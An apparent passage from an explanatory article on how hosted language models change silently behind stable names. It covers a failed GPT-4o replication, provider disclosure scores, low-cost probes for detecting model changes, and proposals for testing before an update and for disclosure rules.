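The difference is much too large to be chance, but other explanations fit the evidence better. The exact zeros are suspicious because the software picks strategies at random, so even a grader with completely different preferences should produce some variation between runs. The score would be exactly 0 if the weights never moved, which could happen if calls to GPT-4o failed or the software couldn't read its replies. In another GPT-4o test in the same paper, the weights were perfectly even and accuracy was zero, and Liu excluded that result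 as a data error.

The effect also came back when Liu ran the experiment ten more times on 27 June, using the same GPT-4o version through a different service, DMXAPI. None of the runs scored 0, and the averages were between 0.95 and 1.25. If OpenAI had permanently changed the model, the effect should have disappeared there too.

The May and June batches had both gone through api2d, a proxy that passes requests to the model. The proxy might have substituted another model, altered the requests or returned errors. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for model substitution. The model that wrote the answers could also have changed, because Liu requested it as `deepseek-chat`, a general name that DeepSeek periodically points to newer versions. The paper describes the DMXAPI runs as an official API replication, but its list of limitations says that nobody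 attempted one.

The experiment shows that a result based on a hosted model can become impossible to repeat within weeks, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed GPT-4o. Liu could have narrowed down the cause by saving a few dozen pairs of answers in May and asking GPT-4o to judge them again in June. If its verdicts had stayed the same, the cause would have been something other than a change in GPT-4o.

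### What providers disclose

Public documents rarely settle such questions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model providers on what they disclose about versions and changes after release. One person did the scoring, and a co-author audited the evidence. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

| What the provider does | Number of providers |
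|---|---|
| Includes a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Documents a version that customers can fix in place | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in a model's behaviour | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Lists which version each general name points to | 2 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

The paper gives both figures for behaviour changes. None of the seven providers with a chatbot disclosed which dated version it was running. A low score reflects missing public information and doesn't show that a provider secretly changed its models.

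Providers give some reasons for changing the model behind a name. Google says its automatically updated names always point to the latest stable model, and Anthropic says its general names point to a recommended version. DeepSeek kept old names working so that existing software wouldn't break. None of these policies explains why a provider would leave a behaviour change out of its changelog.

A provider may not know about an accidental change in time to announce it. In 2025, xAI's Grok ran with altered instructions three times, and the company blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a faulty update for the third. Researchers suspect that some providers quietly switch to cheaper versions of a model, or to lighter models at busy times, but this is conjecture.

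### Fixed versions and their limits

A company can avoid planned switches by requesting a fixed version instead of a general name. The name `deepseek-chat` pointed to successive models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Kaplan also cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a name that OpenAI can point to newer versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

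Using a fixed model version only postpones the change, because providers eventually retire old models. In 2023, OpenAI kept its fixed versions available for only a few months. Providers can also change safety filters, hidden instructions or the way they route requests without changing the model's weights.

The company hosting a model can also affect its answers. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default. Of seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publicly states the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Lower precision saves money but can change the answers. Another host, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old deployments available, which shows that stronger guarantees are technically possible. For most hosted models, a customer has to either trust that the model's name is accurate or test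 its answers.

### Probes for a changed model

The cheapest tests look for any change in the model, without checking whether it affects the customer's work. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages repeated readings and checks whether the averages have moved by more than chance would explain.

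In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method based on repeated algebra questions. The researchers also checked 189 live model services every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it works only where the provider reveals token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the services the researchers could reach revealed these probabilities.

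In a follow-up, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the tokens themselves. They look for prompts on which the model's two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change can then tip the choice. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by Δ, and other tokens are negligible, the model picks the first with probability

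p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / T)),

where T is the temperature. Suppose an update raises Δ from 0 to 0.01. At T = 1, p rises from 50% to only 50.25%, and detecting the difference with 80% power takes more than 600,000 answers before the update and as many after it. At T = 0.01, p rises to 73%, and 66 answers from each period are enough.

To find such prompts, the researchers send each random input three times at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce different answers. For most live services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They tested the method on 131 services and report that it costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also rely only on output.

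These probes can signal a change when the agent hasn't become worse, and they can miss problems in the product. They also bypass the harness, where the Claude Code regressions arose. A company therefore also needs a small fixed set of probe tasks that it runs through its own harness with the settings its customers use. It should run them several times on different days while the agent is working normally, to measure the baseline disagreement rate, and save the full replies. When one of the other probes signals a change, the company can rerun the tasks and compare the new disagreement rate with the baseline.

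Contracts may limit this kind of testing. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses about competing products that could cover it.

### Written requirements and checks before an update

Probe tasks are more useful if the company has decided in advance which changes it will accept. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, April 2026) proposes that companies write down behavioural requirements, group their tests by type of risk, and block an update that fails any group, even if it improves on others. In the paper's example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of database tasks must pass their tests, every structured output must have the right format, and no generated code may violate the security rules.

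The evidence for this proposal is thin. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models, by hand through the web interface. They found failures that an overall score could hide, such as a model that returned JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. They suggest a silent infrastructure change caused this, but with so few runs, the difference could easily have been random variation.

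They also leave open how to set the thresholds. A rule of no security violations, for example, means little unless it specifies the number of trials. To rule out a violation rate of 3% with 95% confidence, a company needs about 100 trials without a violation, and for a rate of 0.3% it needs about 1,000.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter policy for agents in regulated organisations. When a provider releases a new model version, the organisation immediately suspends the affected agent, collects a new baseline, and restores the agent only after it passes its tests again. This policy could take a useful agent out of service over an update that makes no practical difference, and it works only if the organisation knows that the model has changed.

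The shop can use checks like these to block an update only if the old version remains available. With a fixed version, it can test the new model while customers continue to use the old one. If the provider changes the model behind the same name, customers are already using the new one when the tests fail. The shop can then switch to a backup model it has already tested, or send the affected requests to staff.

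Advance notice from providers would give customers more time. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules requiring providers to disclose changes to components such as hidden instructions, filters and routing within a fixed period, update their documentation when behaviour drifts past a threshold, and repeat safety evaluations after large changes in capability. Their thresholds are illustrative, and they expect providers to resist the cost and the loss of flexibility. Because a provider could tune its model to the published tests while the model's behaviour drifted in areas they don't cover, Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones.
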